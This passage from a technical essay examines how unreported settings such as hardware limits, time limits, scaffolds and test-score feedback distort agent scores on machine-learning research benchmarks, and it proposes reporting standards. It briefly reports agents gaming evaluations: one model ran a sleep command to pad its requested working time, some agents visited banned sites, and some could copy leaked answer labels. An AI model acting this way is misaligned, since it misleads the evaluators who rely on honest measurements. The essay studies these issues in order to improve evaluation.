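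By then OpenAI had switched to ten papers, each of which needs less than 10 GB of external data. Smaller downloads make the benchmark easier to run, but the average for half the papers can be quite different from the average for the full set. In AiScientist's results with GLM-5, scores on individual papers ranged from 8% to 61%. The full set averages 33.7%, while the ten highest scores average 44.1% and the ten lowest 23.3%. The average of ten randomly chosen papers would have a standard deviation of about three points around the full score. OpenAI did not choose its ten at random, so the difference could be larger. Scores on the same ten papers remain comparable with each other if the other settings stay fixed.

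The MLE-bench subset has the same problem. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI says it picked 30 of the "most interesting and diverse" competitions from those under 50 GB and under 10 hours, but it doesn't explain what the hours refer to. If they are the engineer's hours that Chan and colleagues used to sort competitions by complexity, the subset excludes all 15 High-complexity competitions, and its medal rate would probably be higher than on the full set of 75. The time limit also varies. Most runs apparently had 24 hours, but some experiments had up to 100, so each score needs a label giving its time limit.

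These gaps matter more in a system card than in a paper about a new scaffold, because OpenAI uses the results to judge risk. It cited these evaluations when it concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it equates with a capable mid-career research engineer. A short time limit or a poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is, which could lead OpenAI to underestimate a risk.

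OpenAI kept MLE-bench for longer than PaperBench. Its 2026 cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 both include an MLE-bench evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five evaluations of AI self-improvement, and PaperBench isn't one of them. OpenAI introduced the suite containing those five with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model covered in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so it had dropped PaperBench by July. OpenAI says it wanted more realistic tasks than the older ones. It says it dropped one other evaluation because models were close to the maximum score and another because some problems were unsolvable, but it gives no specific reason for dropping PaperBench.

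MLE-bench remains in the suite as MLE-Bench Revised, which is in effect a new benchmark. OpenAI kept the most informative of the original competitions and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026, for a total of 72. An agent can make up to three submissions and see its test score after each one, which the original default didn't allow.

This is test-set feedback, but the benchmark limits every agent to the same number of test scores, three. The limit also keeps the advantage from luck small. Under the assumptions used earlier for equally good submissions, picking the best of three by test score adds about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. An agent that learns from each score could gain more.

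OpenAI also changed the scoring. It first uses a more elaborate setup, with extra computation, to produce a range of strong solutions to each problem, and then ranks the tested model's solution among them. No formula converts between these scores and those on the original benchmark. A score of 50% would mean that the model typically ranks in the middle of these AI solutions, whereas 50% on the original benchmark means that it wins a medal against human entrants in half the competitions.

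OpenAI doesn't state the GPU or time limit for MLE-Bench Revised. Another evaluation in the same card asks an agent to improve a small language model by further training. For that evaluation, OpenAI specifies one H100, five hours and internet access, and adds that the full version allows ten hours. It gives these details in a couple of sentences and could do the same for MLE-Bench Revised.

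## Controlled tests of how far settings move scores and rankings

Measuring how much an unreported setting matters requires changing only that setting and rerunning the benchmark. On MLE-bench this can take thousands of GPU hours, and the first attempts, in 2024, used an agent too weak to reveal much. Two of the clearest tests used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that takes less compute to run.

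### A memory limit and what happens when an agent exceeds it

Anthropic found the problem by accident, when its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, but the software that runs the tasks requires two settings, the guaranteed allocation it reserves in advance and the kill threshold at which it shuts the task down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so the software immediately shut down any task that briefly exceeded its memory allowance. The leaderboard's provider followed the same specification but allowed brief excesses.

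Anthropic then ran one Claude model with one scaffold at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no cap at all. It gives these results for three of the levels:

| Resource level | Infrastructure errors (%) | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8 | – |
| 3 times the recommended amount | 2.1 | Just under 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
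| No cap | 0.5 | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

Above that level, the benchmark itself became easier. The error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four, so avoided crashes could account for less than half of the gain even if every one had become a success. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents now being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as running heavy test suites.

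A stated limit is incomplete without a description of how it is enforced. "16 GB of memory" could mean that a task is killed as soon as it exceeds that amount, or that it can use 40 GB for a minute without consequence. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the kill threshold for each task, with the two far enough apart to absorb brief peaks but close enough that the score stays the same.

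The same issue comes up on MLE-bench, where a training script can easily fill the memory. Brilliantov and colleagues rented machines from a provider that ends the whole run when it runs out of memory. Their agent's command tool therefore monitors memory use and kills the current command shortly before that point, so the agent loses one training script instead of the rest of its 24 hours. Two teams could both report 144 GB of RAM but differ in whether a script that uses too much memory ends one command or the whole run.

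Anthropic also tested SWE-bench, which involves fixing bugs in existing software, using 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Five times the usual RAM raised the score by only 1.54 points, which Anthropic attributes to the tasks needing fewer resources. By that reasoning, a benchmark that involves training models, such as MLE-bench, should be more sensitive to memory than either benchmark Anthropic tested, but neither experiment tests this, so the size of the effect on MLE-bench is hard to estimate. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for its other models, but it didn't rigorously test models from other companies.

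Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads under three points until the configurations match. That threshold is sensible for Terminal-Bench but probably too low for MLE-bench, where PiEvolve's 12-hour and 24-hour entries differ by 9.3 points.

### Time limits and the gap between scaffolds

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. More than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% under Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, to 68% under Claude Code. Each scaffold ran different models, so these two figures don't isolate the scaffold's effect.

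A cleaner test ran the same models under two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own baseline, Terminus-2. At the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex. Most of this gap disappeared when the limits were up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

Terminus-2 was therefore mainly slower, and a leaderboard with one fixed time limit would have made it look much less capable. Speed is worth measuring too, but the original scores would mislead a user who can leave an agent running overnight.

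Even with the longer limit, several small open models levelled off well below the top scores. Most of the agents had few timeouts left at the longest limit, so their remaining failures had other causes.

A Terminal-Bench agent that runs out of time has usually left the task unfinished, and only 11.8% of such attempts pass. An MLE-bench agent can save a submission early and spend the remaining hours improving it, so a slow scaffold would more often reduce the quality of its final model than leave it without a score.

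Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts broken runs. In their failure analysis, Buchanan and colleagues excluded the roughly 27% of attempts that ended in provider interruptions, sandbox crashes and similar faults. An agent that passes 60% of the remaining attempts would score about 44% if the excluded ones counted as failures, as missing runs do on the MLE-bench leaderboard.

Repairing faulty tasks also changed scores. The team revised 28 of the 89 tasks and ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, though the order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. One revised task, compiling a C compiler, was also among those where extra memory had helped most in Anthropic's test, so part of the 6-point gain may reflect faults in the tasks.

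### Five systems with the same model, GPU and time limit

The most informative test for machine learning research comes from Brilliantov and colleagues at EPFL and Apple. In October 2026 they published a rerun of four open-source systems alongside their own single-session agent, Malena. Each system had 24 hours per competition on one 80 GB A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of RAM. The team hosted the language models on its own servers, which avoided rate limits.

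The systems work in quite different ways:

- **Malena** is one long session of an ordinary coding agent that reads files, writes code and runs it. If the agent stops before the deadline, the scaffold tells it how much time is left and asks it to continue.
- **AiScientist** is the system of coordinator and specialists from the PaperBench comparison.
- **Arbor** keeps a tree of research ideas and sends separate agents to test them.
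- **MLEvolve** searches a tree of training scripts. The model writes each script as text and cannot run anything itself.
- **ScienceFlow** has one or more workers exploring solutions, which may share the GPU.

The test set contains 30 MLE-bench competitions, of which five are Low complexity, 21 are Medium and four are High. Besides the three competitions with leaked answers, the team repaired one on predicting a molecular property. MLE-bench's version had left out the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which human entrants had received.

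The table shows the medal rates, with each system choosing its own final submission. A dash means that the team didn't run that pair.

| Model | Malena | AiScientist | Arbor | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 50.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | 20.0 | – | 22.2 | – |

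With GLM 5.2, Malena led the best published system by 15.4 points. The 95% interval is wide, from 8.7 to 21.9 points, and covers only the variation between repeated runs, of which there were three or four per competition. It doesn't cover the choice of competitions, but counting the results by competition gives a rough check on that. Malena had the higher medal rate on 12, AiScientist on one, and they tied on 17. If the two systems were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about once in 300 comparisons.

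The ranking depends heavily on the model. Malena tied with Arbor on medals with Kimi K3 and came third with DeepSeek V4 Flash, where its differences from Arbor and AiScientist were within the noise. MLEvolve came last with DeepSeek V4 Flash and first with Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model. With Gemma, MLEvolve led Malena only slightly in medals but by a clear 10.5 percentile points in average position on the human leaderboards.

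Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that elaborate scaffolds add little once a model is good at working on its own. Their results support this for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. They also tested scaffold components separately, and letting the model run code produced the largest gain by far. This helps explain MLEvolve's low scores, since its model can only write scripts and wait for the results.

The comparison matched time and hardware, but not model fees. A typical run with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in model fees for Malena and $2 for AiScientist. Malena resends its whole history at every step, which is expensive even at the discounted price for repeated text. The GPU costs at least $24 per run, so the total costs are proportionally closer than the model fees.

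Systems with the same access to test scores can also differ in how often they use it. The team ran three of the systems on NatureBench, which asks agents to beat results from published scientific papers. Agents can request their test score as often as they like, and the best one counts. The median number of requests was 18 for AiScientist, 16 for Malena and 8 for MLEvolve, so MLEvolve had fewer chances to get a lucky score. With Kimi K3, AiScientist beat the published result on 27.1% of the tasks and Malena on 26.7%, which suggests that Malena's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of research task.

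### How much tuning the rival systems received

Teams usually know their own system best, so their reruns of other systems can make those systems look worse than they are. Brilliantov and colleagues document the work they did to avoid this. Two of the competing systems didn't run properly with GLM 5.2 at first. Some of MLEvolve's requests to the model failed every time because the server required a structured answer before the model had finished reasoning. ScienceFlow sent an empty list of tools, which the server rejected. Both problems might have been mistaken for poor performance.

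The most striking example is a setting that few reports mention. Language models can reason at length or briefly before answering, and the team ran nearly everything at the maximum. This was disastrous for MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Reasoning effort | Median reasoning per request (characters) | Solutions tried per run | Medal rate on 10 competitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 37,124 | 18.5 | 0 |
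| Medium | 7,069 | 62.8 | 25 |

The share of faulty solutions was almost the same at both settings. The long reasoning used up the 24 hours because MLEvolve makes many separate requests and waits for each one. In the main comparison, the researchers ran MLEvolve at the medium setting with DeepSeek V4 Flash and at the maximum with the other three models. They describe the problem as specific to DeepSeek V4 Flash, but they report results comparing the two settings only for that model.

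Giving every system the same setting isn't always fair. For example, the time that "maximum reasoning effort" takes depends on how the scaffold uses the model.

Other checks were less conclusive. Running ScienceFlow with one worker instead of two made no clear difference. Tripling the time Arbor allows for each experiment left its medal rate at 12.5%, but the interval ran from 0 to 50%, so the test could have missed a large effect. The paper reports no such test for AiScientist, the strongest rival with GLM 5.2.

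### The effect of a promised deadline

A time limit also affects an agent's behaviour long before the time runs out. Brilliantov and colleagues ran a stripped-down Malena under several time limits, using a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 29 competitions. Apart from the stated limit and the reminders of the time left, the instructions were almost identical. After the same number of hours, agents with different limits had clearly different scores. The researchers think agents adjust how long they explore before refining what they have.

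The state of a 24-hour run at its halfway point shouldn't be treated as a 12-hour result, because an agent that expected to stop at 12 hours might have skipped a slow experiment or combined its best models sooner. It therefore matters whether PiEvolve's 12-hour entry came from separate runs. Similarly, the many charts that plot an agent's score against time show how runs develop under one time limit, not what the agent would achieve under shorter ones.

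The evidence for the effect comes from one model. The experiment also scored each agent by its best submission on the hidden test, because the stripped-down version could not record validation scores. The size of the effect under normal conditions is unknown.

Even with a fixed limit, the way an agent learns about the time can matter a great deal. In another experiment, Malena ran with GLM 5.2 for 24 hours on the same 29 competitions in several versions:

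| Version | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Default, with tools for checking the time and hardware and for background jobs | 59.4 |
| Without the background job tools | 62.1 |
| Without either set of tools | 50.6 |
| Default plus automatic messages at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time | 48.9 |

Removing the background job tools alone did not lower the score, so the third version probably scored lower because the agent could not check the time. The automatic messages were meant to help but lowered the score by 10.6 points (interval 3.7 to 17.9). The researchers suggest that unexpected messages may distract the agent. A leaderboard would list all four versions under the same setting, "24 hours".

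Models also differ in how they respond to a requested working time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) added a sentence to 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks asking the agent to work for a given period. Nothing enforced the period, so agents could stop early or run over. When the requested time was 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol worked 5 times longer, and Claude Fable 5.1 worked 1.9 times longer.

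Fable responded much more strongly on open-ended tasks, including PaperBench and PostTrainBench (a benchmark of training language models further), than its average suggests. On these tasks, the measured trend implies about 8 times more work for a request 16 times longer, compared with 1.6 times on the other benchmarks. This makes sense because a model can nearly always be improved, whereas a multiple-choice question is finished once it is answered.

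Asking agents to work for the longest time led to a higher score than asking for the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that in 14 of 158 runs, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command to let the time pass. These results are weak evidence about machine learning research in particular, because the suite has only three PaperBench tasks and two from PostTrainBench, and each agent ran each task once per requested time.

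The hours listed on a leaderboard are the time available to an agent, which may be more than it uses. Malena's scaffold tells the agent to continue whenever it stops early. Without that instruction, a model that tends to declare its work finished early might use only a fraction of its 24 hours.

### Why AiScientist's own comparison came out differently

Chen and colleagues, who built AiScientist, ran a matched comparison of their own and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about scaffolds. They used the 22 Lite competitions, with the same GPU and time limit as on PaperBench and three runs of each:

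| Model | System | Valid submissions (%) | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | AIDE | 87.9 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LoongFlow | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AiScientist | 100 | 81.8 |
| GLM-5 | AIDE | 66.7 | 34.8 |
| GLM-5 | ML-Master 2.0 | 100 | 65.2 |
| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 100 | 81.8 |

The 16.7-point lead over ML-Master 2.0 is large compared with the noise. The lead over LoongFlow is only 4.5 points, or one competition per pass through the benchmark. LoongFlow won a medal with every valid submission but had no valid submission in five competitions of each pass. Those failures may have been technical problems that a LoongFlow developer would have fixed. On the other hand, if the team ran LoongFlow's published code unchanged, the hidden test scores also guided its search.

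AIDE did much worse with GLM-5 than with Gemini 3 Flash, but only because more of its GLM-5 runs produced no valid submission. Its valid submissions won medals about 52% of the time with either model. The runs without valid submissions could reflect a real weakness of AIDE or a compatibility problem like those the EPFL and Apple team found in MLEvolve and ScienceFlow.

The two studies differ in most respects other than the time limit:

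| | AiScientist's comparison | Matched rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own system | AiScientist | Malena |
| Other systems | AIDE, LoongFlow, ML-Master 2.0 | AiScientist, Arbor, MLEvolve, ScienceFlow |
| Competitions | 22 Low | 5 Low, 21 Medium, 4 High |
| Repaired competitions | None reported | 4 |
| Models | Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-5 | GLM 5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 31B |
| GPU | H20 | A100 |
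| Runs per competition | 3 | 3 or 4 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies comparing AiScientist, the only system in both, with different opponents. The rerun also found that, with GLM 5.2, AiScientist beat two of its published rivals, MLEvolve by about 8 points and ScienceFlow by about 23. It can be better than most elaborate scaffolds and still worse than a well-run single session, which Chen and colleagues didn't include among their matched systems. The closest system they reported was Codex with GPT-5.5, which scored 68.2% but was again only a reference point.

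The remaining disagreement is about whether AiScientist's organisation helps. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files through which its agents pass on their work, the medal rate fell by 31.8 points. This may not be strong evidence for elaborate scaffolds, because the files may solve a problem that the division of labour creates. Malena uses a single agent with one continuous history, so it has no other agent to pass notes to. When Brilliantov and colleagues encouraged Malena to delegate work to helpers, its medal rate on 14 competitions fell from 55.7% to 45.2%. That drop was within the noise, but it gives no sign that delegating helped.

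The models could explain part of the difference. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, AiScientist did about as well as Malena, and it fell behind only with the two stronger models. If GLM-5 is less able than GLM 5.2 to manage a day's work alone, it would gain more from AiScientist's structure.

The choice of competitions could also matter. The systems had almost equal scores after 24 hours on the five competitions that were easiest for all of them, and Malena's clearest lead was on competitions of medium difficulty. A comparison on Lite, which uses Low-complexity competitions, might therefore show little difference between AiScientist and Malena.

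Tuning is harder to rule out. Four automatic messages lowered Malena's score by more than ten points, about two-thirds of its lead over AiScientist with GLM 5.2. A team that didn't build AiScientist could easily miss a configuration detail with an effect that large. The same applies to AIDE, LoongFlow and ML-Master 2.0 in the other study.

The repairs and the GPU are less likely causes. None of the four repaired competitions is in Lite, so the repairs can't have affected AiScientist's high scores there. Within each study, every system used the same type of GPU, so hardware could change the ranking only if one system depended on it more than another. AiScientist may, because it started slowly in both studies and made up ground late in the run. A slower GPU or a shorter deadline might therefore lower its scores more than Malena's.

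Running Malena on the 22 Lite competitions with GLM-5 would help separate these explanations. A score well below 82% would suggest that the older model needs the extra structure. If Malena matched AiScientist, running both systems again with GLM 5.2 would show whether the gap in the rerun came from the newer model or from the harder competitions. Three runs of one system on Lite would take far fewer GPU hours than the rerun has already used.

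## What a report of a run has to contain

Readers can allow for differences in settings only if teams report them, and many don't. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on the same programming benchmark. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't decide which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

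They then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, including MLE-bench, and four are older tests in which a model just answers questions or writes short programs. The audit gives each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in five fields, for information that is absent, partial or disclosed:

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
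| Benchmark version, task subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model, sampling settings, number of attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures by category | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper got full marks for reporting its scaffold and environment, mainly because none gave a digest of the software environment. A digest is a string computed from the environment's contents, so it changes if anything inside changes. A version label is weaker because someone can later attach the same label to different contents. MLE-bench's instructions explain how to build the environment, but two teams can follow them and get different builds.

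The scaffold field, which the older benchmarks don't have, raises the agent papers' mean, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it pulls the mean down. In their own numbers, the agent papers did better on this field than on average, and leaving it out would lower their mean from 0.38 to 0.36.

One auditor scored everything in a single pass, and according to the paper, a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. Changing three scores by half a point each would move the agent mean by less than 0.04, so the gap between the two groups would remain. However, twelve papers are too few to represent the whole field.

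The MLE-bench row is the least reliable. The web version of the paper failed to load properly, so the auditor scored MLE-bench from the abstract and the code repository. The auditor gave it 0 for cost and wrongly concluded that none of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models in any form. Chan and colleagues reported token counts for a full pass through MLE-bench, which count as disclosure under the audit's own rules. Correcting this raises MLE-bench from 0.30 to 0.50 and the agent mean to 0.40, which hardly changes the overall results.

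The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the teams that later reported results on them. The best evidence on those teams is a March 2026 count by a commenter on the MLE-bench GitHub repository. Of the 28 entries then on the main leaderboard, 15 had full source code, 8 had partial material, and 5 had neither code nor a technical report. The figure of five is probably too high, because the commenter's table lists a paper for Google's two MLE-STAR-Pro entries, which seem to be among the five.

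The figure of 15 also overstates how common full code is, because six of those entries are OpenAI's own baselines from 2024. Only nine of the other 22 came with full code. Even full code doesn't show which machine a team used or which options it chose for the run.

### What existing proposals cover

The most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), comes from another area of AI safety. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Meeting a criterion's minimum usually earns half a point, and many criteria have a stricter version for full credit. For example, a company that runs only part of a benchmark must at least state how many questions it used. For full credit, it must also give the size of the original test and explain how it chose the subset. The company gets no credit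 for citing the benchmark's paper instead of including the information in its own report.

McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other areas, including AI self-improvement. For example, OpenAI's PaperBench result for GPT-5.2-Codex would meet one minimum requirement because the system card states the number of papers, but it would fail another because the card doesn't name the judge.

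Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review agents that operate software, simulated worlds and physical equipment. They propose that every evaluation report six things:

1. the exact model and its reasoning budget
2. the scaffold, including its memory, tools and retries
3. the environment, including network access
4. how many tasks the agent attempted, completed, completed within the rules, and completed with outside verification
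5. repeated trials, costs, delays, human interventions and the severity of failures
6. an archive of the agent's actions and output

The fourth item would be useful on MLE-bench, where an agent can complete a task perfectly by copying leaked labels.

Anthropic's proposal covers only resource limits. Besides the guaranteed allocation and the kill threshold, it asks benchmarks to report the ratio between them.

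The table compares these proposals on the settings that matter for machine learning research.

| Information | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | McCaslin and colleagues | Zhu and Cai | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | Execution environment in outline (minimum) | Only for physical systems | Processor and memory |
| Enforcement of limits | No | No | No | Yes |
| Time limit | Yes | Yes (full credit) | Delays, but not the limit | No |
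| Network access | Only through the list of tools | Tools such as web search (minimum) | Yes | No |
| Stored libraries and notes | No | Not explicitly | Partly, under memory | No |
| Test scores that reach the agent | No | No | Not explicitly | No |
| Selection rule | Yes | Yes (minimum) | Partly, under retries and verifiers | No |
| Task subset | Yes | Size (minimum), choice (full credit) | No | No |
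| Changes to tasks or scoring | Benchmark version | Yes (full credit) | No | No |
| Judge or grader | Version | Model (minimum), modifications (full credit) | Partly, under verifiers | No |
| Number of runs | Yes | Yes (full credit) | Yes | No |
| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of the four proposals explicitly covers test-set feedback, and neither does OpenAI's disclosure request to MLE-bench teams. This is probably because the problem rarely comes up on an ordinary test, where the model answers once and a grader marks the answer afterwards. On MLE-bench, an agent can submit dozens of times in a day on a machine that also holds the answers. None of the proposals covers what information the agent had about its deadline either.

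### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agents.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as advising evaluators to document their protocol settings, choose a number of trials per task, and consider publishing results for individual tasks. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and warns that the conditions under which a task runs can affect results in ways the statistics don't capture. These practices cover repeated runs and, read broadly, hardware and time limits. But a team could follow them conscientiously without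 realising that it should report a kill threshold or a medal stop.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of one setting among many. They run each task five times because two agents with the same average score may fail in different ways, with one always failing the same tasks and the other failing different tasks each time. An MLE-bench team could show which pattern its agent follows by publishing its results for each competition and run.

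In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union published joint guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It builds on the NIST draft but excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about scaffolds and the environments agents run in. Two of its rules are still useful here. Under the first, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the systems they compare, but how strictly they standardise prompts and other settings depends on the purpose of the test. Under the second, evaluators who improve their setup over several rounds should document each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. The second rule would have required Cobra Agent's developers to describe how they used the grader's output for debugging.

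The same document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the ability being tested and not a flaw in the test, and external validity means the result carries over to real conditions. Reproducibility requires reporting most of the information in the table above, since nobody can repeat a run without knowing the GPU and the time limit. But the code is for companies that develop general-purpose models, and most teams on the MLE-bench leaderboard build scaffolds around other companies' models.

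### A minimal record

A record for machine learning research can be short. The one below describes one result, such as one row of a leaderboard. It assumes that the team also reports the exact versions of its model and scaffold, and the model's reasoning effort. With one model, MLEvolve won no medals at one reasoning effort and had a 25% medal rate at another.

| Field | What to report | Measured effect that justifies it |
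|---|---|---|
| Hardware and enforcement | GPU type, number and memory; processor cores; RAM; guaranteed amount and kill threshold; digest of the software environment | AIRA2's medal rate was 41.1% with one GPU and 57.8% with eight |
| Time limit | Hours per task; cap on each script; other stopping rules; what the agent knew about the deadline | PiEvolve scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24; automatic time messages cost Malena 10.6 points |
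| Network policy | Open, filtered or closed; blocked sites; pages the agent opened | About one in ten of Gemini 2.0 Flash's PaperBench runs used a banned site |
| Outside knowledge | Content and origin of any library or notes; earlier attempts at the same tasks | HASTE won medals in 40.9% of competitions at first and 77.3% after retries with stored lessons |
| Grader access | Format check, medal stop, selection by test score or steering; any use of test scores during development | Selecting by test score added 3.1 points for a single agent and 19.7 for a group that exchanged messages |
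| Selection rule | How the system chose its final submission, and how many attempts count | o1-preview's medal rate was 16.9% on average and 34.1% for the best of eight attempts |
| Tasks | List of tasks; how the team chose them; any repairs | Competitions with leaked answers account for 5.3 points on MLE-bench |
| Judge | Exact model; version of the grading code; agreement with human graders | Candidate PaperBench judges ranged from 0.59 to 0.84 in F1 against human grades |
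| Seeds | Runs per task; dates; treatment of missing runs; result of every run | One agent scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at the same paper |
| Cost | Model fees, tokens and GPU hours, with prices and dates | With the same model, a run cost $12 in fees for Malena and $2 for AiScientist |

Among these fields, the evidence is weakest for network policy. Some agents visit banned sites, but OpenAI found similar PaperBench scores with and without browsing in 2025, and nobody has measured how many points open access adds to a current agent's MLE-bench score. Part of HASTE's gain comes from second attempts, so the share due to the lessons is unknown. The F1 scores show that the choice of judge affects accuracy, but not how much a particular score would change under a different judge.

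A report needs the dates of its runs because a company can change the model behind a name without announcing it. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they're busy. It hasn't measured this effect, but suggests spreading runs across several days and times of day.

A study of a different kind of agent supports including the field for repairs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The grader had wrongly failed the agent in 10.7% of them, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often graders wrongly record a success. If teams fix problems like these independently, two scores on the same benchmark can refer to different tasks.

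Dong and colleagues also explain why a list of token counts is not enough to compare costs. Different models divide text into tokens differently and charge different prices for them. They recommend reporting the total cost in dollars, both per attempt and per success. For MLE-bench the second figure would be:

cost per medal = (model fees per run + GPU cost per run) ÷ medal rate

In the matched rerun with GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs and AiScientist in 47.1%. At the minimum GPU price of $24 per run, that comes to:

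- **Malena:** (12 + 24) ÷ 0.625 ≈ $58
- **AiScientist:** (2 + 24) ÷ 0.471 ≈ $55

Malena led by 15 points, but a medal cost about the same with either system. Malena becomes cheaper per medal when the GPU costs more than about $29 per run, because it needs fewer runs for each medal. A team should therefore report model fees and GPU hours separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

Filling in the record doesn't have to take much work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and concluded that the best remedy is software that records the settings automatically. They wrote additions of about 30 lines to make two existing scaffolds save a record at the end of every run, and a script that checks for missing fields. The script doesn't check whether the entries make sense, so it would accept an absurd value for a model setting.

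Software can log the hardware, running time, tokens and number of submissions, but someone on the team has to report whether a developer read the winning Kaggle solutions before writing a library of advice, or looked at test scores while debugging.

Some companies will not want to publish a library or scaffold that they sell. STREAM allows a company to leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party that confirms this in the report. McCaslin and colleagues designed this procedure mainly for dangerous information, but it could work for trade secrets too.

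### The record for one leaderboard entry

Leeroo's entry, with a medal rate of 50.7 ± 1.3%, is a good test case because the team published both a paper and the code for its system, KAPSO.

| Field | What is known | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in some parts; KAPSO | Reasoning effort |
| Hardware and enforcement | One H100, 24 cores, 150 GB of RAM | Kill threshold; digest of the software environment |
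| Time limit | At most 24 hours; a run also ends at $200 or at the first medal | What the agent knew about the deadline |
| Network policy | The system uses web search | Blocked sites; pages opened |
| Outside knowledge | Code repositories, internal playbooks, documentation and papers | Whether any of it contains solutions to the test competitions |
| Grader access | Medal stop | Any use of test scores during development |
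| Selection rule | A run succeeds if any submission earns a medal | – |
| Tasks | All 75 competitions, including the four with leaked answers | Whether the agent used the leaks |
| Judge | Not applicable | – |
| Seeds | Apparently three; missing runs count as failures | Dates of the runs |
| Cost | At most about $200 per run | Actual spending and GPU hours |

The number of seeds is inferred from the standard error. Three passes with 37, 37 and 40 medals, for example, would give 50.7 ± 1.3%.

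A blank in the last column doesn't mean the team hid anything. Someone who read all of KAPSO's code could probably work out whether its prompts mention the deadline, but a record would save every reader from having to do this. Other facts, such as the amount spent and the memory threshold on the team's machines, wouldn't normally be in the code.

The medal stop affects the selection rule and the running time as well as grader access. Leeroo may have used far less than 24 hours on many competitions, so the headline settings could overstate its cost and running time.

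Some entries would leave most of the record blank. Neo scored 34.2% with one A100, 24 cores, 144 GB of RAM and 36 hours per competition. Its team hadn't published a paper or code by March 2026 and didn't disclose which language model Neo used. Neo had 50% more time than Leeroo and won far fewer medals, but readers can't learn much from the comparison without knowing the model.

### From disclosure to comparison

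Complete records of two runs would show that their conditions differed, but not how much of the gap between their scores those differences explain. MLEvolve and PiEvolve both scored 61.3%. MLEvolve had half as much time, but it also had a library of recommended models and, according to the commenter's table, a newer GPU. Having less time would lower its score and the other two differences would raise it, but the records don't show which effect was larger.

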